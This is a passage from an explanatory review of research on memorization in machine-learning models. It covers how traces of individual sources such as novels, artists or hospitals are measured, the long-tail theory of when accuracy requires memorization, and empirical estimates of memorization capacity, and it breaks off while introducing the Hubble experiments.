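# Can training keep category-level competence while suppressing what is specific to individual sources?

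## What it means to learn a category but not its sources, and how this is measured

Machine-learning models learn general patterns from their training examples, but also things specific to individual sources. A language model trained on novels learns how stories work, and it also picks up things that occur in only one of the books. Image generators do the same with paintings, and diagnostic models with scans from particular hospitals. Whether training can keep what is general and suppress what is specific matters to writers and artists who object to copying, to patients whose records end up in training data, and to developers who want a broadly competent model without some narrow ability that came from a few documents.

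A *source* is one origin of training data, such as a document, book, author, artist, hospital or data owner. *Category competence* is the ability to handle new examples of a category, such as writing a new detective story. *Source specificity* is whatever a model can reproduce or recognise only because a particular source was in its training data.

Suppose a language model is trained on 500 detective novels, ten by each of 50 authors. One of the novels, by an author we'll call Harrow, is about a harbourmaster found dead in a locked boathouse. The model might learn exact text from this book and be able to recite the opening paragraph word for word. It might learn facts, such as that the sister killed him with a mooring rope, even if it can't reproduce a single sentence. It might learn Harrow's style, with its clipped dialogue and chapters that end on the weather, and write a new story in that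 style without copying any passage. It might also learn skills that the other 49 authors teach too, such as how to plant a clue in a dull scene so that the solution feels fair.

Whether something is general to the category or particular to a source depends on how many sources contain it. Skills are usually general and text is usually particular, but not always. Plenty of novels contain the sentence "The inspector said nothing", and dozens describe how an inquest proceeds. Conversely, if only Harrow uses a certain trick for faking an alibi, a model that uses the trick probably learned it from Harrow.

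Language models can learn facts without repeatedly seeing the same wording. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted invented biographies into the training data of language models, and for some models they replaced exact repeats with varied paraphrases. The models trained on paraphrases could still supply the personal details when asked in new wordings. When the biographies were repeated many times and the prompt gave only a name, the larger paraphrase-trained model did better than its counterpart trained on exact copies.

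### How the models are trained

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so the higher that probability, the lower the loss. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to lower the average loss over the training text. Developers usually train first on a very large mixed corpus (pretraining) and then, more briefly, on a narrower one (fine-tuning). One pass through the data is an epoch. Researchers usually measure category competence by validation loss, the average loss on text held back from training.

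This objective does not refer to authors. A model can get better at predicting Harrow's next word by learning English, detective fiction, or Harrow's writing, or by memorizing the exact sentence, and each of these lowers the loss.

A text-to-image diffusion model learns from captioned pictures. Training adds random noise to a picture, and the network learns to estimate that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, guided by the user's prompt. When captions name artists, the network can learn to associate a name with a style, which is why users can ask for a painting "in the style of" a particular artist.

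### Measuring what a source leaves behind

The easiest measure to compute compares a model's loss on its training text with its loss on new text. In *SoK*, a survey of definitions of memorization, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) define this gap as expected loss on new data minus loss on the training set. Because the gap is an average, it cannot identify which passages the model memorized, and a few hundred recited sentences would barely change it in a training set of 500 novels. A small gap is also weak evidence that little was memorized. As Usynin and colleagues point out, memorization usually begins before overfitting, the stage at which performance on new data starts to get worse.

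Membership inference applies the same idea to one text at a time. The researcher scores each text by its loss, or some refinement of it, and guesses that the texts with low scores were in the training data. Accuracy is usually reported as the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training text is ranked as more likely to have been seen than a randomly chosen unseen text. Pure guessing gives 0.5. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to calibrate each guess against models trained with and without the text. Even so, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained in the ordinary way, with one pass over a large corpus. For one small model, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when they trained it with two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it.

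The choice of unseen text can matter more than the choice of method. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, ran 18 methods on OLMo 2, a model family whose training data are public, and the best reached an AUC of 0.68. When they mismatched the seen and unseen texts, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42. They also ran a classifier that uses only the words of each text and not the model, a safeguard worth copying. If that classifier beats chance, the seen and unseen texts themselves differ, and the loss gap is partly an artefact of that difference. On their matched texts it scored 0.50, which is chance.

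Part of any drop in loss also comes from learning the category. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) describes how fine-tuning sharply lowers the loss on a field's technical terms in both seen and unseen documents. After training on 500 detective novels, for example, "alibi" and "inquest" become easy to predict even in detective novels the model hasn't seen. To isolate what the model kept from the harbourmaster book, the natural comparison is an unseen novel by Harrow, close in period and subject. If the unseen novel were by another author, the difference in loss would also include what the model learned about Harrow's writing in general.

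Extraction is a blunter and more persuasive test. The researcher supplies the opening of a passage and checks whether the model produces the rest. In the version that Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, use, the opening and the continuation are 50 tokens each, and the score is the probability of generating the continuation exactly:

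p = P(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × P(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × P(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

The probability of generating a 50-token passage is the product of 50 token probabilities, so it is tiny unless nearly all of them are close to one. At 90% per token, the product is about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. In an older form of the test, the model generates one output, always choosing its most likely token, and the passage counts as extractable only if the output matches it. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) gives an example of a passage this test misses. The correct token ranked second at one position, so the output diverged and the passage counted as not extractable.

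Extraction tests measure whether a model can reproduce text from its training data. They give no information about style or skill and little about facts, and a model that fails to reproduce a text may still have retained something from it. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how extractable a text is and how well membership inference works on it, so the two tests detect different traces.

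It can also err in the other direction, by labeling common text as memorized. If a model continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe", the reason may be that John Doe is a common placeholder name. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization in Large Language Models* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026), which gives this example, divides the probability of a continuation after its own opening by its average probability after openings drawn at random from the training data. A high ratio ties the continuation to that specific opening. In the largest models tested from two families, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that the usual criterion labels memorized failed the ratio test and looked like commonplace text.

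Counterfactual memorization deals with the commonplace directly, by asking what the model would have done without the passage. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted the definition from Vitaly Feldman's work on when accuracy requires remembering single examples:

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x ∉ S]

Here x is a training example, S a random subset of the training data, A the training procedure, and M the model's performance on x, which they measured as the share of next tokens it predicts correctly. E is an average over many subsets and training runs. They trained 400 models for each dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents, so roughly 100 models were trained on any given document and 300 were not. An all-capitals news report scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it predicted 65 percentage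 points more of its tokens correctly than the other models did. Stock-options articles written from a template, with many near-copies elsewhere in the data, scored below 0.04.

This measure comes closest to what source specificity means, but it takes a lot of compute. It can also miss memorization when the training data contain duplicates. If an omnibus edition in the data includes the harbourmaster novel, removing the single volume changes almost nothing, and the score is near zero even though the model may have memorized the book. Researchers therefore have to remove every copy together. The measure is also defined by performance on x itself, so it doesn't capture Harrow's influence on new stories unless researchers measure performance on those stories instead.

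To measure style, researchers train a second network to turn each work into a list of numbers, with similar lists for works in similar styles. Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, trained one on about 512,000 images covering 3,840 style tags. During training they flipped and rotated the images but did not blur or recolour them, because blur and colour are part of style. They average the lists for an artist's paintings into a prototype and score a generated image by its similarity to that prototype. After inspecting images for 96 artists, they suggest that a score below 0.5 is a sign that the artist's style is absent and a score above 0.8 is a strong sign that it is present.

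Those cut-offs are rules of thumb. In a collection of 1,119 artists, the nearest match found by the best version of the network was by the right artist about 65% of the time. Somepalli and colleagues also define style as belonging to an artist *or a movement*, so a high score for Seurat might reflect pointillism that the model learned from other painters.

This problem is worse for scores of prose. Wang (2023), in *Authorship identification under domain shift*, reviews evidence that measures of an author's style also pick up topic, genre and occasion. In one controlled experiment, accuracy at identifying authors fell from 100% to 44.6% when the researchers swapped the training and test domains. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, explain that authors return to the same subjects, so a network that learns to recognise authors may be learning to recognise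 their subjects. If Harrow always writes about harbours, a model that only stops writing about harbours could appear to have lost Harrow's style.

All the measures so far use the model's predictions or output, whereas a probe uses its activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes as it processes a passage. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict the source from these activations. With 50 equally represented authors, chance accuracy is 2%. A probe can find traces that never appear in the output, for instance in a model that declines to imitate Harrow but still represents Harrow's prose distinctly. Low accuracy may only mean that the probe was too simple. High accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the passage itself contains clues to its source. A model never trained on Harrow would still represent clipped dialogue differently from flowing dialogue, and a probe could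 learn the difference. Topic can provide clues too. Wang reports that in probing studies, the accuracy of author identification is only loosely linked to the amount of stylistic content.

### Why the size of the source matters

A source can be an author, such as Harrow, or a single work, such as one of Harrow's ten novels, and suppressing the author is a different task from suppressing one novel. The distinction is clearest in differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much adding or removing one unit of data, such as a novel or all of an author's work, can change the trained model. A parameter ε sets the limit. Apart from a small allowance, the probability of any given training outcome can change by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 7.4 at ε = 2.

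The strength of a differential privacy guarantee depends on whether it covers a document or a person. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the simplest conversion, in which a guarantee of ε for one document becomes kε for a person with k documents. For an author with a hundred documents, ε = 2 becomes ε = 200, and a factor of e^200 is too large to be a meaningful limit. Tighter calculations exist for the standard training algorithm, but even with them, a guarantee for one document is not a guarantee for its author.

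Google pretrained its language model VaultGemma under differential privacy with an even smaller unit, a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma* that the model essentially does not know a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally supply a fact that appears in many. A novel of 100,000 tokens fills about a hundred sequences. The name of Harrow's murderer would appear in many of them, so the guarantee would not hide it.

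A fine-tuned model can reveal whose writing it was trained on, even when it is tested only on text it never saw. In *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on emails, social-media comments and news articles. They then compared how likely a person's fresh writing was under the fine-tuned model and under a reference model. On some datasets, this identified almost perfectly whose writing had been in the fine-tuning data. Protecting individual examples with differential privacy only partly prevented this.

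Their analysis treats the training distribution as a mixture,

D = α₁D₁ + α₂D₂ + … + αₙDₙ

where Dᵤ is the writing of author u and αᵤ is that author's share. Under idealised assumptions, the average trace of an author is at most αᵤ times a measure of how far the author's writing differs from everybody else's. If all the books are of similar length, Harrow's share is 0.02. A prolific author leaves more of a trace, and so does an odd one.

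Learning a category without its sources stops making sense when the category has only one author. The sum in the formula then has one term, so the category and the source are the same distribution. Suppose only Harrow writes detective novels narrated by the murderer. Nothing in the data then distinguishes that narrative device from the way Harrow writes dialogue or describes weather. Adding a second author who used the device would help, but adding more books by Harrow would not.

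### The two-part test

Training has kept a category and suppressed a source when the model remains competent on new examples of the category and the measured trace of the source falls to the level of a model that never saw it. The same model must meet both conditions, because either is easy to meet alone. Ordinary training produces the competence, and an untrained network has no trace of any source.

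The new examples should come from new authors. A detective novel by a fifty-first author is a fairer test of competence than an eleventh Harrow novel. Anything the model knows about Harrow lowers its loss on the Harrow novel, so that loss should rise when suppression works. Counting the rise as lost competence would penalise successful suppression.

The trace need not fall to zero, because a model can sometimes complete a text word for word even after every exact copy has been removed from its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues pretrained language models and collected 50-token sequences that the models could complete word for word from the first half. They then deleted every exact occurrence of these sequences from the training data and trained again from scratch. The new models still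 completed about 40% of the deleted sequences. Some of these had near-duplicates or shorter fragments elsewhere in the data, and others were simply predictable, such as counting patterns. When they also deleted partial matches, about 1% remained. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the exact-deletion experiment on a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and reports that many of the memorized sequences were software licences and other boilerplate.

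So a suppression method that leaves 40% of a set of passages completable may have removed everything it could. The gap between 40% and 1% is also a reason to check the baseline. Saying that a model was not trained on a source means little until someone has accounted for reissues, quotations and plot summaries, which can contain the same material.

For the detective model, the baseline is a second model trained on 490 novels by 49 authors. Few experimenters have the compute to train a second large model. Wei and colleagues included a baseline by training models in pairs, one on a standard corpus and the other on the same corpus with extra passages inserted. They randomly assigned each passage to appear between 0 and 256 times. The passages assigned zero appearances serve as a further control within the same model.

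Their results also show how much the choice of measure affects whether a suppression method passes. In an eight-billion-parameter model, loss revealed a trace of Wikipedia passages inserted four times, while extraction showed nothing until sixteen copies. A method judged by extraction alone would therefore have passed at four copies even if it suppressed nothing. Wei and colleagues call their evaluations lower bounds on what a model has memorized, and likewise, a test that finds no trace does not rule out memorization.

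The two requirements can also conflict. If the model trained without Harrow is worse at detective fiction by new authors, then training on Harrow taught something general. To pass the test, a model must keep that general ability while showing no measurable sign that it was trained on Harrow.

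## Theory on when accuracy requires remembering single examples

A model can learn about a rare kind of case only from the training examples that show it. If there is just one such example, suppressing what the model learned from that source may reduce accuracy on new cases. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) calculated how much accuracy is lost for classifiers, which are models that give each input a label, such as "benign" or "malignant" for a scan. In this theory, a source is a single training example, and remembering it means remembering its label.

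### Feldman's long-tail argument

Feldman treats data as a mixture of subtypes. Photographs of birds, for instance, include many species, some in close-up and some half hidden in foliage. A few subtypes are common and many are rare, a pattern called a long tail. In the basic model, all members of a subtype have the same label, and the learner is not given the frequency of any particular subtype.

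Some subtypes turn up exactly once in the training data. If the trained model mislabels that one example, it will mislabel new members of the subtype too, so the expected cost is the share of new data that belongs to the subtype. Adding up these costs gives Feldman's bound:

err(A) ≥ opt + τ₁ × E[U]

Here A is the training procedure, err(A) is its average error rate on new data, and opt is the lowest average error rate that any procedure could reach with the same amount of data. U is the number of training examples that are the only one of their subtype and that the trained model still gets wrong, or leaves "unfitted". E[U] is its average over possible datasets and training runs. The remaining symbol, τ₁, is the expected frequency of a subtype that appeared once:

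τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

In this formula, n is the number of training examples, α is the frequency of a subtype, and E averages over the frequencies a subtype might have. A subtype with frequency α appears exactly once with probability nα(1 − α)^(n−1). The formula gives the mean of the possible frequencies, weighted by that probability, and the factor n cancels. The full theorem adds similar terms for subtypes that appear twice, three times and so on.

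Suppose a model learns from 10,000 labelled scans, 2,000 of which are each the only example of their subtype. If these subtypes have an average frequency of 1 in 20,000 (τ₁ = 0.00005), together they make up 2,000 × 0.00005 = 10% of new scans. If the model fits none of the 2,000, its accuracy is 10 percentage points below the best achievable. If it guesses between two equally likely labels, it gets half of these new scans right and loses 5 points. If the average frequency were 1 in a million, the loss would be at most 0.2 points.

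The figure of 1 in 20,000, or 0.5/n, is close to what Feldman computed for data that follow Zipf's law, where the i-th most common subtype has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subtypes and 50,000 examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only one of their subtype. A model that does not fit these single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimum, which is about 15% with ten equally common labels.

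The 2,000 scans need not be equally useful. Perhaps 1,000 of them belong to subtypes that each account for 1 scan in 10,000, and the other 1,000 are oddities that will never recur, which gives the same average. A learner that could tell them apart could ignore the oddities without losing accuracy. But a single scan does not show how common its subtype is, so the learner has to fit all 2,000 to be sure of fitting the useful ones. The argument even covers some wrong labels, because fitting the given label is the best choice as long as it is still the most probable one.

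Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, criticize existing theory for grouping valid but atypical examples with errors. Their survey describes signs that might separate the two, such as whether independently trained models agree about an example. If those signs are reliable, a developer could train a model without fitting the errors, but the model would still have to fit the 1,000 useful scans.

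A model can fit an example without memorizing it. Feldman counts a label as memorized only when its counterfactual memorization is high, meaning the model needed that example to get the label right. If general knowledge of tumours already gives the right label for 1,400 of the 2,000 scans, a model that memorizes nothing mislabels the other 600 and loses 3 points instead of 10. The argument also requires that fitting one example improves predictions for the rest of its subtype. Feldman shows this holds for nearest-neighbour methods when subtypes are well separated and for some linear classifiers, but only argues it is likely for deep networks.

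### Tests on image and text classifiers

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (a much larger set of photographs). Retraining without each example enough times to average out chance would take millions of runs for 50,000 examples, so they estimated counterfactual memorization from models trained on random subsets containing 70% of the data. They trained 2,000 models for ImageNet and 4,000 for each of the other collections. An example's influence on a test image is likewise the difference between how often models trained with and without the example label that image correctly.

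On ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The memorized examples therefore contributed more to accuracy than randomly chosen ones, but the difference was less than one percentage point.

The evidence from individual pairs of images is stronger. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorized training image strongly influenced accuracy on a test image of the same class. When they removed the training images in these pairs, overall test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop. Of these, 774 depended strongly on only one training image, as the theory predicts for rare subtypes.

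Some of this is an artefact of how people collected the photographs. CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicates, and the pairs with the highest influence were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together. But more than 80% of the pairs had lower influence, and most showed similar but separate scenes. MNIST, where the images vary little and each class has many examples, yielded only 35 pairs.

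Removing an image is also harsher than training on it without memorizing it, because the model loses any general lesson the image held. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a more direct test that keeps every image in the training set but penalizes memorization. On a version of ImageNet with deliberately uneven class sizes, the model trained with the penalty did not learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. For larger classes, the penalty sometimes improved accuracy and sometimes did not. The cut-off of 80 comes from one model with a very strong penalty, which may have blocked some ordinary learning too. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) gives a related explanation for why differentially private training does badly on atypical examples, which is that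 recognising them depends on memorized detail.

The pattern also appears in text classification. Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, ranked training examples by estimated memorization for three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, whether one sentence follows from another, and which topic a question belongs to. In all three, removing the most memorized examples hurt test accuracy markedly more than removing random ones. The most memorized negative reviews were atypical, with 36% positive phrases on average compared with 23% for all negative reviews. These results are still about labels, and a model can remember that an atypical review was negative without being able to reproduce its text.

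### Storing whole examples

Remembering one of ten labels takes only three or four bits. But to use the label, the model must recognise new members of the subtype, which requires keeping something about the example itself. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) constructed tasks in which the model has to keep nearly everything about it.

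In one of them, each example is a string of d bits, and the model must identify the subtype of a new string. Every subtype fixes the values of a small random set of positions, and the other positions are random in each example. With 10,000 bits and a thousand subtypes, each subtype would fix a few hundred positions. A learner with one example of a subtype cannot determine which positions those are. A new member matches the example at all the fixed positions and about half of the others, so it matches only slightly more often than an unrelated string. To detect so small a difference reliably among a thousand subtypes, the model has to compare a large share of the positions, so it has to store the example's bits at those positions.

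Brown and colleagues measure what the model stores as

I(X; M | P)

where X is the training set, M the trained model and P the process that generated the data. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing M reduces uncertainty about X, here for an observer who already knows P. This is *unintended memorization*, the information a model holds about its particular dataset beyond what it knows of the process behind it. They prove that any learner whose error is within a small constant of the optimum must store on the order of nd bits of it. The whole training set contains only about nd bits, so the model stores a constant fraction of everything it saw, most of it irrelevant to the task.

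They prove a similar result for a task modelled on text prediction. Each subtype has its own random reference string, and each example is a noisy copy of the string's opening, cut off at a random point. The model must predict the next bit. A test passage may stop anywhere, so the model has to keep almost the whole opening. It keeps the noise as well, because it cannot separate noise from signal.

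Brown and colleagues separately tested whether the stored details can be extracted, which the theorem does not show. They trained simple classifiers on synthetic data from the cluster task. By querying the classifiers alone, they recovered an average of over 97% of the bits of examples that were the only ones of their subtype.

How far this applies to real text is less certain. The proofs assume that subtypes are independent, so learning about one doesn't help with another. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this is a big simplification for language or images, though they expect weaker versions of the result to hold without it. The result depends on the learner being unable to tell useful detail from useless detail. A model trained on 49 other detective writers is better able to tell them apart, because it has plenty of evidence that victims' names rarely matter to how a plot works and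 that the timing of an alibi often does.

### How the requirement falls with more examples

Brown and colleagues' lower bound relies on subtypes with a single example. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, extended the theory to subtypes with several. Their proof starts from the fact that two members of a subtype may resemble each other only weakly, so most of what a model knows about its training examples is no help with a new one:

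I(model; new example) ≤ ρ × I(model; training examples)

The number ρ is the largest fraction of the model's information about its training examples that can also be information about a new example. Accurate prediction requires at least some constant amount of information about the new example, so the model's information about its training examples must be at least that constant divided by ρ. In the cases studied, each example has d features, and a single training example of a subtype gives a ρ of about 1/d, so the model must hold on the order of d bits. With n examples of the subtype, chance details partly average out, ρ rises to about n/d, and the requirement falls to about d/n bits. Subtracting the model's information about the subtype as a whole leaves unintended memorization of the same order.

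For 10,000 features, the minimum is 10,000 bits with one example of the subtype and 1,000 bits with ten, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A simple procedure comes close to this minimum by averaging the examples and keeping only about d/n of the features. When the features are binary, almost no unintended memorization is needed once n exceeds roughly √d log d, which is about 900 here. In Brown and colleagues' cluster task, the requirement falls much faster, by a factor of four with each additional example.

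A model may still have to store a lot in total even when it sees a few examples of each subtype. With k equally common subtypes and about k log k training examples, hardly any subtype appears only once, so the older theorem does not apply. Feldman and colleagues show that for slowly declining cases, an accurate model must store on the order of nd bits, up to logarithmic factors.

Other recent work limits how widely such results apply. *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025) considers convex optimization problems for which earlier work had proved that an adversary can pick out most of an accurate learner's training examples from a list of candidates. It shows that random projection and lossy compression can turn such a learner into one that does not memorize in this sense and has comparable generalization error (the gap between performance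 on training data and on new data). *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) reviews this line of work and concludes that whether memorization is necessary depends heavily on how one defines it and represents the model. The lower bounds for clusters still stand, since they concern different problems and count bits instead of identifiable examples, but they do not establish that learning in general requires memorization.

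Arbitrary facts, such as a person's birthday, are an exception to the decline because a model cannot infer them from other facts, however many examples it sees. In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) divide a model's information about its training data into reusable rules, facts that the rules do not determine, and unintended memorization of which examples happened to be in the sample. They then analyze random facts, in a setting where few plausible claims are true. If a model accepts every true claim, it also accepts at least a fraction e^(−R) of the false ones, where R is the information it stores per fact in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Keeping that fraction below 1 in 1,000 takes about 10 bits per fact, however well the model has learned the rules.

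### Categories with many sources and with few

These theorems concern correct predictions about rare subtypes. None requires a model to reproduce wording, and none includes a measure of style. Feldman and colleagues connect them to language models by pointing out that predicting the next token is also classification, with the preceding text as the input and the token as the label. Rare contexts then correspond to rare subtypes. The analogy is reasonable, but nobody has proved the bounds for a language model trained on real text.

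Feldman's bound also assumes that new data come from the same mixture as the training data, so forgetting a subtype lowers accuracy only if the subtype recurs. The sister with the mooring rope will not turn up in a novel by a fifty-first author, so forgetting her does not make a model worse at detective fiction. But an ingenious way of faking an alibi may well turn up again, even if Harrow was the only author in the training data to use it. Remembering it could help even if it recurs in a different setting. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proves for a linear model that retaining features seen rarely, or even once, can improve predictions on new combinations of them.

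When many sources cover a subtype, the theory gives little reason why accuracy should depend on remembering any one of them, because the model can average out what is peculiar to each. But the theory only bounds what a model needs to store, and a model trained in the ordinary way may store much more. Feldman and colleagues also assume that examples are independent. Ten novels by Harrow are not, so for suppressing an author, we should count how many authors cover the subtype.

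A large category can still have thinly covered subtypes. Among 500 detective novels, forty might have a locked room and only one a murderer who posts the poison in advance. More data solves this if the list of subtypes is fixed. With 1,000 equally common subtypes, hardly any would appear only once after several thousand independent examples. But some subtypes will always be covered by only one source if new ones keep appearing as the collection grows, as they do under Zipf's law with a long enough list. Feldman proves that leaving such examples unfitted adds negligible error on new data when no subtype has a frequency near 1/n, where n is the number of examples. Every subtype is then either common enough to appear many times or too rare to matter.

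Suppressing what is specific to individual sources can greatly reduce accuracy on a category with few sources. The toy case gives an estimate of this loss, which is the number of subtypes that only one source covers times their average frequency in new data, excluding those the model could get right from general knowledge. If only one hospital's scans include a certain tumour and nothing else in the data indicates how to recognise it, a model cannot diagnose that tumour reliably and also behave as if it had never seen those scans.

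## Measurements of how memorization grows with model size, repetition and data

The theory so far gives lower bounds on what an accurate model must store. Researchers need full control of the training data to measure what language models store in practice. Some train models on random sequences, which contain nothing general to learn. Others insert chosen texts into an ordinary corpus and vary the number of copies.

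### Counting memorized bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, adapted Brown and colleagues' definition of unintended memorization so that it applies to one trained model and one text. They measure information by compression. A language model that gives a text x the probability p(x) can encode it in about −log₂ p(x) bits, so predictable text has a short code. Unintended memorization is the number of bits that the trained model saves compared with a reference model, which stands in for general knowledge:

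mem(x) = log₂ [max(p_model(x), p_ref(x)) / p_ref(x)]

Suppose the reference model assigns a passage from Harrow's novel a probability of 2^−150 and the trained model assigns it 2^−30. The passage takes 150 bits to encode with the reference model and 30 with the trained model, so the trained model has memorized 120 bits of it. If both models assign the passage the same probability, the measured memorization is zero, even if the trained model can reproduce the passage word for word. The rest of the trained model's ability to predict the text counts as generalization.

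The score depends on the choice of reference model. For real text, Morris and colleagues used references trained on a larger dataset that included the smaller model's training data. Such a reference would have been trained on Harrow's novel too, and anything it memorized from the book would count as general knowledge.

Random data avoids this problem because the true probabilities are known. Morris and colleagues generated sequences of 64 tokens, choosing each token at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 704. No sequence helps predict another, so any saving must come from memorization. They trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on increasingly large sets of sequences and added up the bits saved. The models memorized small sets completely, but for larger sets the total levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million parameters,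 the plateau was about 25 million bits, the content of about 36,000 sequences.

Across model sizes, memorization plateaued at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These are lower bounds, since a better training procedure might get the models to memorize more.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on deduplicated web text. Loss on new text rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity, then fell quickly once the dataset exceeded it. They suggest this may be because a model without room for every text has to share information between texts, which leads it to learn general patterns. With enough data, the models completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen. So when every text appears only once, ordinary training on a large dataset can prevent most exact recitation that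 depends on having seen the source.

### Why the estimates differ

Experiments with facts give lower figures. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies and estimated a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter, counting only the information in the facts. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) uses the same approach, with each person's attributes amounting to about 47.6 bits. *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France", except in its smallest datasets. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, November 2026) gives the lowest estimate, 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter, for random binary sequences.

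The difference is partly due to what counts as memorized. Morris and colleagues add up every bit saved, including bits from partly learned sequences. Nguyen and colleagues count a sequence only when the model predicts at least 90% of its bits correctly, so a sequence with 80% predicted correctly adds nothing to their total.

Memorization also depends on the number of exposures. Nguyen and colleagues trained their models on some sequences far more often than others, following Zipf's law. Their settings imply that the rarest of the 100,000 sequences appeared only about 42 times during the training of their 12-layer models. Basareh and colleagues report that Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of capacity fell from 2 bits per parameter to 1 when each fact appeared 100 times instead of 1,000.

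Researchers also differ in which parameters they count. In Basareh and colleagues' largest experiment, with 49,920 facts, 99% of the parameters were in the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token. Counting every parameter gives about 2.2 bits per parameter, while leaving out the table gives about 150. Numerical precision can also affect capacity. According to *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li found that compressing each parameter to 8 bits barely affected capacity, while compressing it to 4 bits cut capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter.

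### An average novel's share

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits. Spread evenly over 500 billion training tokens, that is about 0.058 bits per token. A 100,000-token novel's share is 5,760 bits, or 720 bytes, which is about 120 words of plain text. The share would be 400 bytes at 2 bits per parameter and 100 bytes at 0.5.

The model can fit more of the novel into 5,760 bits by storing only what it cannot already predict. If Harrow's prose takes 3 bits per token to encode with general knowledge alone, those bits would cover only about 1,900 tokens, or 2% of the novel.

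But a model need not divide its capacity evenly. A passage that appears 256 times counts 256 times in the training loss, so memorizing it lowers the loss far more than memorizing a passage that appears once, and uses no more capacity. Repeated text also needs little of the total. For example, a model with 28.8 billion bits of capacity would use less than 1% of it to store 80 million tokens of inserted text at 3 bits each. Nguyen and colleagues note that production models can recite much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, far more than an even share would allow.

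Average results are also a limited guide to membership inference, which is guessing whether a text was in the training data. Morris and colleagues fitted a law in which the success of guessing from loss depends on the ratio of model capacity to dataset size. It predicts that this method will do no better than chance on the average text once a model has seen 100 or more tokens per parameter. They tested the law on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Where it predicted a score of 0.75 (chance is 0.5), they observed 0.71 for the larger model and 0.66 for a smaller one. The law was fitted to deduplicated text, so it does not cover a novel with many copies in the training data.

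### Repetition and model size in Hubble

Wei and colleagues designed their Hubble models to measure the effect of repetition directly. The eight core models cover every combination of two sizes (1 billion or 8 billion parameters), two amounts of training data (100 billion or 500 billion tokens), and training with or without inserted text. The inserted text includes 1,000-character passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies of invented people, chat logs and benchmark questions.

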